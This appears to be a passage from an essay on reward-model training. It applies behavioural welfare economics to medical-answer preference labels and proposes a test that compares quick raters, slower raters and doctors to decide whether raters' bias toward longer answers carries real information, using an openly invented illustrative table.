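*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that purification needs only the structural kind, and so doesn't require an inner agent who reasons perfectly. This answers the complaint about implausible psychology fairly well. But Joe could make his choices consistent by always taking the fruit or always taking the cake, so consistency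 alone doesn't identify his true preference. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, rival approaches differ mainly in whether they require a person's true preferences to be the same in every context or defer to the person's choices.

The objection is much weaker where raters are judging facts. Infante and colleagues themselves make an exception for households that buy electricity on a complicated tariff when another supplier sells the same electricity for less. One tariff is cheaper whatever the buyer thinks, so an observer can reasonably call the more expensive choice a mistake. Similarly, a rater who picks an answer with the wrong medical dose because it looked thorough has made a mistake, and a doctor can establish this without a theory of what the rater really wanted.

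Preferring a correct dose to a wrong one is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but hardly anyone would reject it. It gives the developer some pairs in which the better answer is known, much like the mazes for which Shah's learner was given people's goals. But if one answer has a small error and the other is accurate but too dense for a patient to follow, facts alone don't settle which is better, and someone has to decide how to weigh clarity against accuracy.

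### A test for particular shortcuts

Developers could use checkable facts to decide whether a particular shortcut carries knowledge. The earlier proposal was to compare raters' bonus for length with doctors' verdicts. A stronger test would add judgments made with time and tools, and would report each type of question separately:

1. The developer draws random pairs of the current policy's answers, as in the earlier proposal, but first sorts the questions into types, such as missed doses, side effects and general explanations.
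2. Some raters judge each pair in two minutes. Others get twenty minutes and a medical reference work. Chance decides who goes into which group, and nobody judges the same pair twice.
3. Doctors list what a good answer must mention, using only the question. They then check the claims in each answer one at a time, separated from the text, so that length and layout have less influence on their verdicts.
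4. For each type, the developer calculates how often the longer answer was better and how often each group chose it.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Type of question | Doctors found the longer answer better | Quick raters chose it | Unhurried raters chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed doses | 50% | 75% | 55% |
| Side effects | 72% | 75% | 74% |
| General explanations | 50% | 75% | 75% |

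For missed doses, the quick raters' preference for longer answers is mostly an error that they correct when given time and tools. The developer should reduce the weight of length or pay for slower labels. For side effects, the preference matches the facts, and removing it could discard true information. For general explanations, the extra length doesn't affect accuracy, but raters want it even when they have time. That may be a taste or an error that raters don't correct with more time, and the developer would have to ask readers what they find useful.

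Slow judgments can't replace the doctors' verdicts. If quick and slow raters share a misconception, they will agree with each other, and comparing their judgments would misclassify the shared error as knowledge. Quick raters could also be more accurate than slow ones, a less-is-more effect.

These percentages don't show whether a reward model still needs length once it has read the answers. To find out, the developer could take a debiased reward model and fit, for each type of question,

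log odds that the longer answer is better = a × (its lead in the debiased score) + b.

If b is close to zero, debiasing removed no useful information about the average pair. If b is 0.85, the longer of two answers with equal scores is better 70% of the time, so debiasing removed real evidence. If b is negative, the model still overweights length.

The doctors' time may be the main expense, but a developer who only wants to know whether one correction helped can save much of it by having doctors check only the pairs on which the original and corrected reward models disagree. Pairs on which the models agree can't show which one is better. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, balancing the data changed the preferred answer in roughly 26 of every 100 pairs. At that rate, about 1,540 pairs would yield 400 disagreements, enough to estimate to within five percentage points how often the corrected model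 was right about them. Five types of question would need 2,000 checks, or about 330 hours of doctors' time at ten minutes each.

The result would apply to other medical questions only if raters use length the same way there. Shah and colleagues made a similar assumption about their simulated people and called it strong, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. A developer can check this assumption by predicting the length bonus for a new type of question and then having doctors verify a small sample. Tone and tact can't be checked this way because there is no independent fact to verify.
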